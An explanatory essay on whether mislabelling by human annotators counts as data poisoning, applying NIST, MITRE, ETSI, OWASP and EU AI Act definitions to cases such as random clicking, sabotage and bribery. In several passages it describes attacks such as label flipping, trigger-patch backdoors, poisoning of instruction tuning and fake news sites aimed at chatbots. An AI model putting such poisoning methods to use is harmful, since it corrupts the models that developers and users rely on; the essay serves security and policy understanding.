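# When wrong human labels count as data poisoning

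## How human labels reach a model and how they go wrong

Many AI systems learn from examples that people have labelled. A label is the answer attached to a training example, such as "spam" on an email or "response A is better" on a pair of chatbot replies. The people who supply labels, called annotators, include paid labellers, raters of AI responses and ordinary users whose feedback a company collects. A wrong label may be an honest mistake or part of a data poisoning attack, and it is rarely possible to tell which from the label alone. In computer security, data poisoning means an attack in which an adversary controls part of a model's training data, though published definitions differ on what else counts as a requirement.

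In September 2026, a contractor who had worked on models for various AI companies admitted to the news site 404 Media to paying "zero attention to the results" and choosing at random, or else deliberately choosing the worst response to sabotage the models' training (Cox, *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI*, 2026). The contractor doubted that it made much difference, since hundreds of other people were rating responses too. The quotation ends, "it does feel like I'm getting paid to make AI worse" (Slashdot, *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired For Using AI To Train the AI*, 2026).

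Most of Cox's article concerns a different kind of misconduct, which is using AI to do the work. Three other contractors on OpenAI projects said that the rules forbid this, and two of them said that people had lost their jobs for it. One called it "pretty much the one thing that will get you kicked off ASAP". Another admitted to it and showed Cox what they presented as a termination letter, which cited problems with the "authenticity" of their work. Mercor, which hires such contractors, told Cox that it removes anyone it confirms has used AI to complete a task. The projects can include more than ten thousand people, according to an internal document, and some of them check the others' work for repetitive wording, AI-style punctuation and suspiciously quick completion. The checkers are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which their instructions describe as unreliable.

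The would-be saboteur is one anonymous person, and nothing in the account ties the sabotage to OpenAI's models in particular. But the person's two habits, choosing at random and choosing the worst response, make a useful test case. Whether either habit counts as data poisoning depends partly on how a label gets from an annotator's screen into a model.

### From a click to a trained model

In the simpler route, people give each example a class label, which puts it into a category, and a classifier learns from those labels to assign categories to new examples. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) had three students, all native speakers of Setswana, label 3,565 tweets as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. Suppose one student marks a neutral tweet "negative". If the other two mark it neutral, the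 majority label is still correct. If one of them makes the same mistake, "negative" becomes the tweet's final label. If all three choose different labels, the tweet is left out of the classifier's data.

During training, the classifier gives each surviving tweet a probability for every category. The training procedure then adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, to make the recorded label more probable. Ordinary training doesn't check whether that label is true. If the students recorded "negative" for a neutral tweet, the procedure adjusts the classifier towards "negative" even if it had rightly given "neutral" a probability of 90%. Each adjustment is small, and the model's behaviour reflects the sum of thousands of them.

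A preference label, which records which of two responses is better, usually goes through more steps before it reaches the model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook, explains that developers want such labels because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, and people find it much easier to tell a good answer from a bad one than to write a good one. The annotator reads a prompt and two responses, A and B, and picks A. The developer stores A as "chosen" and B as "rejected". Both responses may be wrong, in which case the label means only that A is less bad.

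From many such pairs the developer trains a reward model, typically a language model altered so that it outputs a single score for a response. Call the chosen response's score minus the rejected response's score *d*. The reward model's estimate of the probability that a person would prefer the chosen response is

1 / (1 + e^(−d))

and training minimises the negative logarithm of that probability, a quantity known as the loss. Take a reward model that already scores A two points above B. It gives A about an 88% chance of winning. A label in favour of A produces a loss of 0.13 and a slight push to widen the gap. If the annotator picks B instead, the loss is 2.13, and the push is stronger and runs the other way.

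Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) then uses these scores to train the language model that will serve users. The language model generates new responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the language model towards responses that score highly, with a penalty for moving too far from its starting point. This step doesn't use the annotators' labels directly. A wrong label acts through the reward model, so it can change the scores of responses that no annotator read.

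*Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced DPO, which trains the language model on preference labels without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. The formula above still applies, with a different *d*. For each response, the developer takes the logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the language model and its probability under a fixed reference copy. In DPO, *d* is the chosen response's figure minus the rejected one's, multiplied by a constant that governs how far the model may move from the reference. Every update widens the gap in favour of the chosen response, so if the annotator chose the worse one, the error directly affects the model that users will talk to. Lambert's derivation shows that the updates are largest where the model's current ranking contradicts the label.

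AI models now produce many preference labels, which once came only from people. Lambert writes that it is unknown how the leading companies mix human and AI labels, but that they still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage.

### What an annotator controls

In ordinary rating work the annotator controls the label and little else. An earlier article, *Inside ‘Project Lily’* by Cox (2026), describes the routine of hundreds of OpenAI contractors. They pick a task from a dashboard, read a real ChatGPT user's prompt, summarise what they think the user wants, and then rate and critique several responses. The user wrote the prompt and ChatGPT wrote the responses. The contractor can choose between tasks, but the prompt appears only after the choice. (Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.)

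Annotators sometimes create the data themselves, for instance by writing a caption for a video. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (Harvey, Koenecke and Kizilcec, 2026) calls this "production" and separates it from labelling and evaluation. Evaluation can involve writing as well. In an early Anthropic interface that Lambert reproduces, annotators held a conversation with the model and then chose between two possible replies, so the same person supplied both the prompt and the preference label. In longer conversations with a choice at every turn, the exchange normally continues from the chosen reply, so each choice also shapes the next example. Practitioners have asked whether the person who wrote the prompt should label the replies, because a model trained on such labels might learn to flatter.

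Chatbot users are in a similar position. When an application asks them to choose between two replies or click thumbs up or down, they supply both the prompt and the label. Developers may train on that feedback or only use it to compare models, depending on the application.

Annotators seldom control whether their labels are kept. In the Setswana project, a majority could overrule any single student. According to Lambert, companies that buy preference data from a vendor expect to discard some of it for poor quality, and more from the first batches than from later ones.

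### Where wrong labels come from

Machine-learning researchers call wrong labels in a training set "label noise", usually regardless of whether anyone made them wrong on purpose. Wrong labels have at least eight possible causes.

| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| Slip | The annotator prefers A and hits the button for B. |
| Fatigue | After three hours, the annotator marks an angry tweet "neutral", like the nine before it. |
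| Unclear instructions | The guidelines ask for the "more helpful" response. The developer meant the more accurate one, and the annotator picks the longer one. |
| Misread scale | The annotator enters 5 to praise A, on a scale where 5 means that B is much better. |
| Random clicking | The annotator picks A without reading either response. |
| Work passed to an AI tool | The annotator pastes both responses into a chatbot and submits its choice. |
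| Sincere disagreement | The annotator prefers a blunt medical answer that most colleagues find unkind. |
| Deliberate mislabelling | The annotator sees that A is right and B is wrong, and picks B for that reason. |

Opinions differ on how much wrong labeling is innocent. Harvey and colleagues reviewed 132 publications on annotation quality and interviewed ten people who had worked on annotation teams. Much of the published research concerns crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, and their attempts to game the task. The interviewees mostly had good-faith errors in mind, such as those caused by tiredness or by judging a text's sentiment from keywords instead of reading it. But all ten held research roles and had been annotators themselves, so they may have been thinking more of colleagues than of crowdworkers.

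Labeling mistakes can start with how annotators read. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used a mouse-tracking interface to follow annotators' reading and raises the possibility that people who read only part of a response miss something relevant. In its data, however, reading less was not associated with more disagreement.

The evidence on fatigue is better, but it also shows how hard it is to separate one source of error from another. In the Setswana project, agreement among the three students fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the seventh, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Over the same period, two of the students increasingly gave the same label several times in a row, which Abdulmumin and colleagues read as a sign of mechanical labelling. The later batches also coincided with the students' deadlines and tests. But most of the disagreements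 were between "negative" and "neutral", where the researchers see real ambiguity because political comment in Setswana is often indirect or ironic. Even a careful student could therefore label such a tweet "neutral", so the label alone doesn't show that the student was tired.

Working conditions can also lead to wrong labels. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a Communications Workers of America report based on a survey of 160 US data workers, found that 87% regularly received tasks for which they lacked adequate training. Of those who worked to an estimated time per task, more than half felt that the estimate was often too short for accurate work. Median pay was $15 an hour. Although the union advocates for workers, one would expect these conditions to cause errors even among people trying to do the job properly.

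Labeling instructions are often vague, sometimes deliberately in preference work. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) observes that many projects leave the criteria for a good response underspecified, especially when the annotators are experts, and rely on the reward model to learn them from the annotators' choices. Even experts then take lazy shortcuts when they judge citations. Words such as "helpful" and "harmless" mean different things to different people, according to *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026), and an annotator who is unsure but must answer may give a label that reflects no preference. In perception systems, *Data Annotation Quality Problems in AI-Enabled Perception System Development* (2025) similarly traces confusion between categories to ambiguous or shifting guidelines.

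Misreading a rating scale can reverse an annotator's labels. Lambert shows two five-point scales side by side. On the scale for rating a single response, 5 means "excellent", while on the scale for comparing two responses, 1 means that A is much better and 5 means that B is. An annotator who treats the comparison scale as a rating of A will record the reverse of every preference except the ties. Developers commonly reduce these scales to "A or B" before training, so the resulting labels look the same as those of someone who picked the worse response each time.

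Careless labelling means giving a task less attention than it needs, without trying to give wrong answers. The simplest form is clicking at random. Carelessness can affect a large share of a workforce. *Who is the Pronoun Pro?* (2026), which compared how well people and language models work out whether "they" refers to one person or several, had to disregard 23 of its 41 crowdworkers. All 41 were still paid, so the cost of 100 usable examples rose from $40.98 to $93.33. The paper attributes the problem to inattentiveness and the general quality of the answers, but does not establish how many of the 23 were clicking at random and how many found the task hard.

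The practice for which Cox's contractors lost their jobs is also common elsewhere. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) surveyed researchers about crowdsourcing. Of the 100 who had crowdsourced written answers, 44 had seen responses they took to be AI-generated. Earlier studies estimated that around a third of crowdworkers use AI for writing tasks. These figures are for written answers and may be a poor guide to rating work, where a click on A or B leaves no prose style to inspect. Even when an AI tool's choice matches the one the annotator would have made, Harvey and colleagues count it as a fault if the purpose was to learn what humans prefer, because the label comes from the wrong kind of source.

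When annotators sincerely disagree, "wrong" may not be the right word for either label. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes building reward models from curated preference data, reports repeatedly finding pairs so ambiguous or dependent on context that trained annotators could not confidently say which response was better. *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition* (2026) draws on earlier work that separates true errors from human label variation, in which annotators give the same item different but valid labels. A developer who keeps only the majority's label will still count the minority's as noise.

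The contractor in Cox's article admitted to deliberate mislabelling, which means giving a label because one believes it to be wrong, but did not say how often it happened. In the same sentence, the contractor also admitted to clicking at random, which will sometimes select the worst response anyway.

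## What published definitions of data poisoning require

Most published definitions describe data poisoning as an attack, so they require an attacker and exclude honest mistakes. They vary more in their other requirements, and their wording often fits a hacker better than someone employed to label data. A few looser definitions don't require an attacker.

### The adversary in NIST's definition

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks on AI written for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines data poisoning as an attack "in which an adversary controls part of the training data". Its glossary, which is meant to give different fields a common vocabulary, also has an entry for label flipping, a type of data poisoning in which the adversary can change only the training labels. An ordinary rater is in nearly the same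 position.

The glossary doesn't define "adversary", but the rest of the document makes the meaning fairly clear. In the part on classifiers and other predictive systems, an attacker who poisons data may want to make the system useless, for instance by making it worse at everything, or to make it produce particular outputs. Vassilev and colleagues describe both as "deliberate interference". An adversary in this sense must intend to interfere, but needn't have a particular wrong answer in mind.

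The adversary also does not need to understand the model. Vassilev and colleagues give label flipping as a simple example of a black-box attack, which requires little or no knowledge of the system. They add that degrading a whole model this way may take a large percentage of bad labels. However, the definition does not require the attack to succeed.

In their executive summary, Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that design and implementation flaws can make a system inaccurate without any adversary, and they leave such flaws out of the taxonomy. They don't mention mislabelled data at that point, but unintended labelling errors seem to belong with those flaws.

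NIST's taxonomy is voluntary guidance, and Vassilev and colleagues note that different communities use the terminology in notably different ways. A company can call every bad label "poison" without breaking any rule, although this departs from NIST's usage.

### From spam filters to labels

The emphasis on adversaries reflects the research's origins in computer security. According to Vassilev and colleagues, the first known poisoning attack dates from 2006. It targeted software that wrote signatures for detecting worms, malicious programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. The software looked for features shared by samples of suspicious network traffic. Researchers generated suspicious traffic with fake shared features, which caused the software to produce misleading signatures.

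Two years later, other researchers attacked spam filters that learn which words are typical of spam. They generated spam containing long runs of words from legitimate email, so that the filters learned to associate those words with spam and blocked more of the messages people wanted.

The label "spam" was correct in that attack. The attacker did the damage through the text of the emails, which someone else labelled. An annotator, by contrast, usually controls the labels but not the texts. Attacks that do not change the labels are now called "clean-label" poisoning. Vassilev and colleagues consider them realistic where an outside process assigns the labels, as when attackers submit files to a security service and antivirus software decides which ones are malicious.

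*Poisoning Attacks and Defenses on Artificial Intelligence* (2022), a survey of more than 80 papers, also dates the first research to the mid-2000s, but places widespread study in the late 2010s. The first backdoor attack by poisoning came in 2017. A backdoor is a behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The researchers added a small patch to some training images and changed their labels to a class of the researchers' choice. The classifier then assigned that class to any image with the patch. The attack required control over both the images and their labels.

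The classic attacker in data poisoning research is an outsider who gets bad data into someone else's training set, often by writing it. Definitions from that research can be hard to apply to someone the developer has asked for labels.

### Labels that were never right

Some definitions seem to cover only data that was fine before an attacker tampered with it. NIST's glossary entry on label flipping refers to "changing" labels. *Securing Artificial Intelligence (SAI); Data Supply Chain Security* (2021), a report from the European standards body ETSI, defines the similar term "label modification" as tampering with labels to affect a model's classifications. An annotator who picks the worse of two responses usually isn't changing or tampering with a label, because no earlier label exists.

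Vassilev and colleagues probably didn't mean to exclude such cases. Their longer description of label flipping includes training examples with "incorrect or altered labels", and a label can be incorrect from the moment someone enters it.

MITRE's *ATLAS* (2026), a US non-profit's catalogue of attack techniques against AI systems, has the clearest wording on this point. Its entry on training data poisoning covers adversaries who add, remove or modify samples, "alter labels or annotations", or "manipulate feedback and data-collection processes". Choosing the worse response on purpose can fairly be called manipulating feedback, whether or not an earlier label existed.

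That wording dates from July 2026. An earlier version, which MITRE's *Poison Training Data* preserves, already covered changes to labels, but it described the result as a hidden vulnerability that a trigger activates later. That description did not clearly cover someone who only wanted to make a model worse. The current entry lists degraded performance as a possible result, along with targeted errors, unsafe behaviour and backdoors.

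ATLAS also briefly covers hired labellers. According to its entry on compromised data, companies often use outside labelling services to create private datasets, and an adversary can poison a dataset by modifying the labels such a service generates. This sounds more like someone interfering with the service's output than like one of its workers, though the entry doesn't exclude a worker who is the adversary.

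### Purpose and success

Several definitions depend on the attacker's aim. In ATLAS, adversaries manipulate data "to influence the resulting model's behavior", and poisoning "may" have harmful results, so a failed attempt would still fit the definition.

*Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (ETSI, 2025), a European Standard, defines data poisoning as a "type of adversarial attack where malicious data is introduced into training datasets" to compromise a system's performance or behaviour. It defines an adversarial attack as an "attempt" to manipulate a model, so the attack doesn't have to succeed under this definition either.

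This definition is also hard to apply to labels, but for a different reason. ETSI describes adversarial attacks as using "specially crafted inputs", and an annotator can click on response B without crafting much. It's also unclear how a click could be malicious data unless the annotator's purpose makes it so. In that case, the same click on the same pair of responses could be malicious data from one annotator and an ordinary error from another. ETSI's entry on cleaning data is consistent with this reading, since it lists errors and inconsistencies separately from malicious content.

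*LLM04:2025 Data and Model Poisoning* is an entry in OWASP's list of ten security risks for applications built on language models. It states that data poisoning occurs when data "is manipulated to introduce vulnerabilities, backdoors, or biases". The definition does not specify who manipulates the data, but the words "to introduce" imply a purpose, and OWASP calls poisoning an integrity attack.

OWASP's examples are broader than its definition, since three of the five risks it lists involve no attacker. Users may "unknowingly" enter sensitive information that later appears in a model's output, developers may train on unverified data, and weak access restrictions may let unsafe data in. The list makes more sense as a set of problems that call for the same precautions, such as tracking where data came from and vetting its suppliers, than as a claim that all unverified data is poisoned.

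An attack on a dataset needn't target a model. MITRE's *Erode Dataset Integrity* describes a separate ATLAS technique in which adversaries poison or manipulate part of a dataset to make it less useful, reduce trust in it and waste the time of people who correct it. An annotator could do this even if the developer discarded every bad label before training.

The newest international standard on the subject is ISO/IEC 27090, which covers security threats specific to AI systems, including data poisoning. Its entry in the catalogue of Serbia's standards institute, ISS's *ISO/IEC 27090:2026* (2026), gives a publication date of 14 October 2026. According to the independent commentary in ISO27001security's *ISO/IEC 27090*, the standard mainly covers deliberate attacks by capable adversaries and largely leaves out accidents and insiders at the organisations that develop or use AI. If so, it may offer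 little help with hired annotators, who are more like insiders than hackers.

### The EU AI Act and "unauthorised third parties"

The EU's AI Act mentions data poisoning in Article 15, which sets accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity requirements for high-risk AI systems. These include some systems that assess creditworthiness or help decide university admissions. Nolte, Rateike and Finck explain in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) that separate rules cover general-purpose models, such as large language models. Article 15 therefore doesn't apply to a chatbot's underlying model merely because contractors rated its responses.

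Article 15(5), reproduced in the European Commission's *Article 15*, contains the cybersecurity requirement. Its opening sentence requires high-risk systems to withstand "attempts by unauthorised third parties" to change their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. It also requires, where appropriate, measures against "attacks trying to manipulate the training data set (data poisoning)". The word "trying" means an unsuccessful attack counts.

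A hired annotator fits the opening words badly. The annotator may well be a third party, especially if an outside company does the hiring, but has permission to enter labels. One could reply that this permission doesn't cover labels the annotator knows to be false, so "unauthorised" would describe how the person used their access rather than the access itself. Article 15 doesn't settle which reading is correct.

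Another way around the problem is to rely on the later passage, which names data poisoning without repeating the word "unauthorised" and so may cover attacks by anyone. But it may only spell out what the opening requirement involves, in which case the same limit applies. In discussing Article 15(5), Nolte and colleagues use the phrase "malicious third parties", which would suit a saboteur on the payroll much better than the article's own word, "unauthorised", because a person can be both malicious and authorised.

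Careless labelling seems to fall under Article 15(4) of the Act, which requires high-risk systems to be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies. Nolte and colleagues read this provision as covering unintentional causes and Article 15(5) as covering intentional ones. They connect Article 15(4) with machine-learning research on noisy data, which would include accidental labelling errors. But Article 15(4) refers to errors within the system or the environment in which it operates, which fits a system in use better than a labelling project that ended months earlier.

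Article 10, on data and data governance, is a closer match. As adopted in 2024, it requires providers of high-risk systems to manage how they prepare their training data, including annotation and labelling. It also requires the data to be as free of errors as possible. Neither requirement depends on why a label is wrong. A provider therefore has to deal with deliberate mislabelling under Article 10 even if the annotator was authorised and Article 15(5) doesn't apply.

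It still matters which part of Article 15 applies. Nolte and colleagues point out that systems must be "as resilient as possible" to accidental errors under Article 15(4) but only "resilient" to attacks under Article 15(5). They suggest that the lower standard makes sense because providers have less control over unauthorised outsiders. This reasoning is weaker for annotators, whom a provider can select, train and check. Supervising annotators is largely an organisational task, and Article 15(5) mentions only technical solutions, while Article 15(4) requires both technical and organisational measures.

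EU law isn't consistent about intent, either. Nolte and colleagues note that the EU's earlier Cybersecurity Act covers accidental threats as well as deliberate ones. Yet the AI Act treats a certificate under that law as evidence that a system meets the Article 15 cybersecurity requirements the certificate covers. Nolte and colleagues warn that this mismatch may create regulatory ambiguity.

None of these requirements for high-risk systems applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that an amending law took effect on 27 July 2026 and extended the deadlines. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, in fields such as employment and education, and 2 August 2028 for AI embedded in regulated products. The general application date had been 2 August 2026.

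Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026) gives the same two dates and notes that the delay allows time for technical standards. The European Commission had asked the standards bodies CEN and CENELEC to produce these by April 2025, but work was still under way in July 2026. Providers that follow the finished standards will be presumed to comply with the Act, so the standards could settle much of how Article 15 applies to annotators.

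### Accidental contamination

Some definitions of data poisoning include accidents. *Data Poisoning*, a glossary entry from NHIMG, a group that specialises in the security of machine accounts, defines it as "deliberate or accidental contamination" of a data source that influences a system's behaviour, and lists a "careless contributor" among the possible culprits. Under this definition, an annotator who clicked at random could poison a model without intending to.

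The same group, NHIMG, has a stricter glossary entry, *AI Data Poisoning*, which requires an adversary and contrasts poisoning with accidental errors in data quality. The entry also acknowledges that vendors disagree about whether poisoning must be intentional. One of its examples is a system that accepts feedback from "weakly vetted annotators", whose repeated biased ratings distort the reward signal. The example doesn't specify whether the annotators intended this.

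Other vendors use consistently stricter definitions. Vectra AI's *Data poisoning* defines the term as "deliberate corruption" of data so that a model behaves as an attacker wants, and includes preference data among the targets. Vendors' glossaries don't settle what the term means, but they show that people working together could use it differently.

Academic usage also varies. *Data Leverage* (2020) is about how the public can put pressure on technology companies through the data it supplies or withholds. It defines data poisoning as "contributing harmful data" and gives "clicking randomly" and entering fake information in a user profile as examples. In context, the clicking is a tactic for affecting the company, so the example doesn't establish that all random clicking is poisoning. Someone who clicks at random to finish a shift sooner has a different purpose, even if the clicks look the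 same. However, the short definition doesn't mention purpose, so it could cover either person.

*Data Leverage* also distinguishes between people who poison data alone and organised groups that coordinate. Its definition doesn't require more than one person, so a contractor acting alone can meet it.

There is little evidence about which meaning practitioners use most. *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?* (Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues, 2020) cites a survey in which people in industry ranked data poisoning as their greatest concern among threats that included model theft. But the ranking doesn't show what respondents took the term to cover. Some may have been thinking of hostile outsiders, and others of a badly run labelling project.

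### The definitions compared

In the table below, "implied" means the wording suggests a requirement without stating it. A new label that is wrong from the start counts as a change to the data.

| Definition | Adversary? | Intent? | Lack of authorisation? | Change to the data? | Actual effect on the model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vassilev and colleagues, for NIST | Yes | Implied by "adversary" | No | Yes, through control of part of it | No |
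| AI Act, Article 15(5), from the European Commission | Yes | Yes | Yes, in the opening words | No, an attempt is enough | No |
| MITRE, current ATLAS entry | Yes | Yes | No | Yes, including feedback | No |
| ETSI, 2025 standard | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| ETSI, 2021 "label modification" | Implied | Yes | Perhaps implied by "tampering" | Yes | No |
| OWASP | Implied | Implied | No | Yes | No |
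| Vectra AI | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear |
| NHIMG, stricter entry | Yes | Implied, though it notes that vendors differ | No | Yes | Unclear |
| NHIMG, broader entry | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| *Data Leverage* | No | Not stated | No | Yes | Unclear, but the data must be "harmful" |

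## Testing an annotator's conduct against the definition

The definitions that require an adversary vary in wording, but applying them to an annotator involves the same four questions. The order matters because a "no" to an early question usually settles the case.

1. Did the person supply data that a model was going to learn from?
2. Did they believe the label was wrong, or not care whether it was right?
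3. Were they trying to change the model in a way its developer would have refused?
4. Did the model change as a result? (Most definitions don't require this, since an attempt is enough.)

The question about training data rules out false labels that no model learns from. For instance, if a developer uses thumbs-up clicks only to compare models, a false click distorts the comparison but doesn't count as data poisoning.

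In the question about belief, a "wrong" label is one that incorrectly answers what the developer asked. An annotator who thinks a guideline is silly still knows which answer it requires.

A correct label doesn't always clear someone of poisoning if they also wrote the text. *Poisoning Language Models During Instruction Tuning* (2023) found that attackers could change how a model treats a phrase of their choice, across many tasks, with as few as one hundred correctly labelled examples. The question about belief works well for most hired annotators, who control only the labels. Chatbot users also write the prompts, so a correct label proves less and their intent matters more.

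The question about aim includes the words "would have refused" because conscientious annotators are also trying to change the model. A person's aim is what they are trying to do to the model, and their motive is why. If one person tries to damage a model out of spite, another for money and a third to save humanity, all three have the same aim.

The table gives a verdict on nine kinds of conduct, assuming in each case that the labels were meant for training.

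| Conduct | Believed the label wrong, or didn't care? | Tried to change the model? | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest slip | No | No | Not poisoning |
| Misread scale | No | No | Not poisoning, even if every label is reversed |
| Random clicking for pay | Didn't care | No | Careless labelling, not poisoning |
| Banned use of an AI tool | Sometimes didn't care | No | Breach of the rules, not poisoning |
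| Choosing the worst answer on purpose | Yes | Usually | Poisoning, if the aim was to affect the model |
| Taking a bribe to mislabel | Yes | The briber did | Poisoning |
| Rejecting the guidelines on principle | Wrong by the guidelines, right in their own view | Depends | Poisoning only if they secretly tried to shift the model |
| Coordinating false feedback | Yes | Usually | Poisoning, if the aim was to affect the model |
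| Sabotage too small to matter | Yes | Yes | Poisoning that failed |

### Mistakes and shortcuts

An annotator who prefers A but clicks B by mistake thinks they have entered A, so this is not an attack. The same is true of an annotator who misreads the comparison scale, no matter how many labels this reverses.

Criminal law offers a useful comparison, though mislabelling needn't be a crime. The *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a model for US states, treats a mistake of fact as a defence if the mistake rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. For example, someone who takes a stranger's umbrella, thinking it their own, isn't a thief. By the same reasoning, an annotator who enters 5 in the belief that 5 means "A is excellent" isn't poisoning the data.

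A misreading can also make all of a would-be saboteur's labels correct. Someone who tries to favour the worse response every time but has the scale backwards will record the better one. This person has still attempted to poison the model, because they intended the labels to be wrong.

It's harder to judge an annotator who discovers after 200 tasks that they had the scale backwards, and says nothing for fear of losing the pay. They know the labels are wrong, so their silence is dishonest and the developer has good grounds to dismiss them. But they are trying to keep their money rather than change how the model behaves, so the developer has poor grounds to call them an attacker.

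Using an AI tool against the rules is similar. One contractor who lost their job for it told Cox, "I just needed a little boost". An annotator like this may think the chatbot's choice is at least as good as their own, or may not care, but either way they are trying to finish the task. This could still do damage, since AI models trained on AI-generated text can get worse, a problem known as model collapse. It would be poisoning only if the annotator used the tool in order to cause that damage.

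### The random clicker

Random clicking is the hardest of the careless cases, because the clicker expects to make errors without wanting them. The *Model Penal Code* has a vocabulary for this. It recognises four grades of fault, which for the result of an action are roughly as follows:

- **Purpose:** causing the result is the person's conscious object.
- **Knowledge:** the person is aware that the result is practically certain.
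- **Recklessness:** the person consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it.
- **Negligence:** the person should be aware of such a risk.

For recklessness and negligence, the lapse must also be a gross deviation from the way a law-abiding or reasonable person would behave.

The Code applies these grades to each element of an offence separately. That helps here because the clicker's attitude to the labels differs from their attitude to the model.

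Suppose every pair contains one clearly better response. An annotator who clicks at random will pick the worse one half the time. The chance of getting ten pairs in a row right is 1 in 1,024, and for twenty pairs it is about one in a million. Anyone who clicks at random for a whole shift is practically certain to enter some wrong labels. If they realise that, they are mislabelling knowingly, even though they don't know whether any particular click is wrong.

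Harm to the model is much less certain. The clicker may suspect that random clicks will damage it and carry on, which is reckless. They may never have thought about it, which is negligent at most. Or they may believe, perhaps correctly, that a few hundred random clicks are too small a share of the labels to affect the model. If the risk really is tiny, the clicker may not be negligent about the model, although they are still cheating their employer.

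The random clicker is not trying to harm the model in any of these versions. If every click happened to be right, a saboteur would have failed, but the random clicker would have lost nothing and would probably be relieved.

Purpose may be too strict a standard for definitions of data poisoning that don't mention intent. The Code accepts recklessness when the law defining an offence doesn't specify a state of mind. By analogy, these looser definitions can fairly be read to cover an annotator who saw the risk and ignored it. MITRE's and NIST's definitions can't be read this way, because MITRE's refers to adversaries who manipulate data in order to influence a model, and NIST's describes deliberate interference.

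The objection is strongest when the random clicker is the only annotator on a small project. Labeling the entire dataset at random is practically certain to leave the developer with a useless classifier, and the annotator knows this but wants only the pay. Under MITRE's wording this still isn't poisoning, because the annotator isn't trying to influence the model. Under NIST's wording it is debatable, because someone who foresees the damage and goes ahead can be said to interfere deliberately. In practice, the developer may have little reason to treat this annotator more leniently than a saboteur.

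Random clicking as a deliberate tactic to make the model worse is poisoning, because the aim is there.

### Choosing the worst answer

The contractor who picked the worst response on purpose told Cox that they wanted to sabotage the training. If that is true, those labels meet the definition. The labels the contractor chose at random may not meet it, because the contractor gave no separate reason for them. One annotator can therefore produce both poisoned and careless labels.

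An annotator might deliberately choose the worst answer to find out whether anyone checks the work, or to get back at a supervisor whose team has to meet an accuracy target. Those labels are just as false as ones chosen to harm the model, but the annotator's aim is different.

The contractor also doubted that the sabotage made much difference, but wasn't certain, and so could still have been trying to change the model. People often try things they expect to fail, such as winning a lottery. Someone who was certain that the labels would have no effect, and picked the worst ones to let off steam, would not be trying to change the model.

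A bored rater who sabotages a few labels by marking down good answers is poisoning the data, even if the attack is weak. *Wild Patterns Reloaded* (2022), a survey of poisoning research, describes much stronger attackers, who manipulate a fraction of the data to cause as many errors as possible, but that description concerns how strong an attack can be, not what counts as one. There is also a practical reason to count attempts regardless of their effect. If a hundred raters each sabotage a few labels, the model may be damaged even though each rater can truthfully say that their own share made no difference. Under a definition that required an effect, none of them might count as having poisoned it.

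### Rejecting the guidelines

Suppose the guidelines tell annotators to prefer the response that declines to discuss drug doses. One annotator, a nurse, thinks refusing is dangerous because people will guess the dose. Whether the nurse's conduct counts as data poisoning depends on what the nurse does next.

The nurse might complain or skip those tasks, neither of which adds wrong labels to the data. The nurse might also read the guideline as allowing exceptions and label accordingly, which is sincere disagreement. Or the nurse might understand the rule but be unable to choose an answer they consider harmful. They would then knowingly give a label that is wrong by the developer's standard, but they would do it to keep a clear conscience.

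The nurse is poisoning the data if they enter answers that break the rule in order to make the model discuss doses, and hide this from the developer. This is true even if the resulting model is better, because the definitions concern control over someone else's model and don't exempt people with good medical judgement. Such an exemption would also excuse anyone confident enough in their own opinions.

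Workers can also object to a project openly. Koebler (2026), in *'AI Is African Intelligence'*, reports on Kenya's Data Labelers Association, which is fighting the low pay of the people behind AI training. An organised dispute like this can harm a company more than a few bad labels would, but it isn't poisoning because nobody has falsified anything.

### Bribed labellers

*Poison the Well* (Falk and Brown, 2023), a policy paper for Australia's Cyber Security Cooperative Research Centre, warned that hostile parties could pay labellers to corrupt training data. It argued that poorly paid workers in developing countries might be especially vulnerable, naming Kenya, Uganda, the Philippines and Venezuela. It mentioned Kenyan workers who had labelled disturbing text for OpenAI at about $2 an hour. In one example, labellers mark material about child abuse as something harmless, such as a tree or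 a cat. The paper also suggested that a foreign state might work through corrupt officials instead of approaching workers directly.

They stated that this was a hypothesis and that there was no evidence of such attacks. Part of their argument relies on a finding that poisoning 0.01% of training data can be effective. That finding is a poor guide to how many labellers someone would have to bribe, because it comes from research on data collected from the web, in which $60 was enough to buy domains and fill them with chosen images.

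No confirmed case of a bribed labeller seems to have become public since. The closest is Cox's contractor, who described sabotage on their own initiative. *The next election influence campaign will target your AI chatbot* (Johnson, 2026) reports organised manipulation elsewhere, by a network of fake local news sites across 14 US states that researchers believe is meant to make chatbots favour certain political candidates. Whoever runs such a network doesn't need an insider and only has to publish pages where AI companies' crawlers will find them.

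If a bribery case did emerge, the briber would clearly be an adversary, since they would control part of the training data through the labeller. The labeller might want only the money. But a labeller who accepts payment to enter particular wrong answers has agreed to carry out the briber's plan, so it makes little sense to call their conduct careless.

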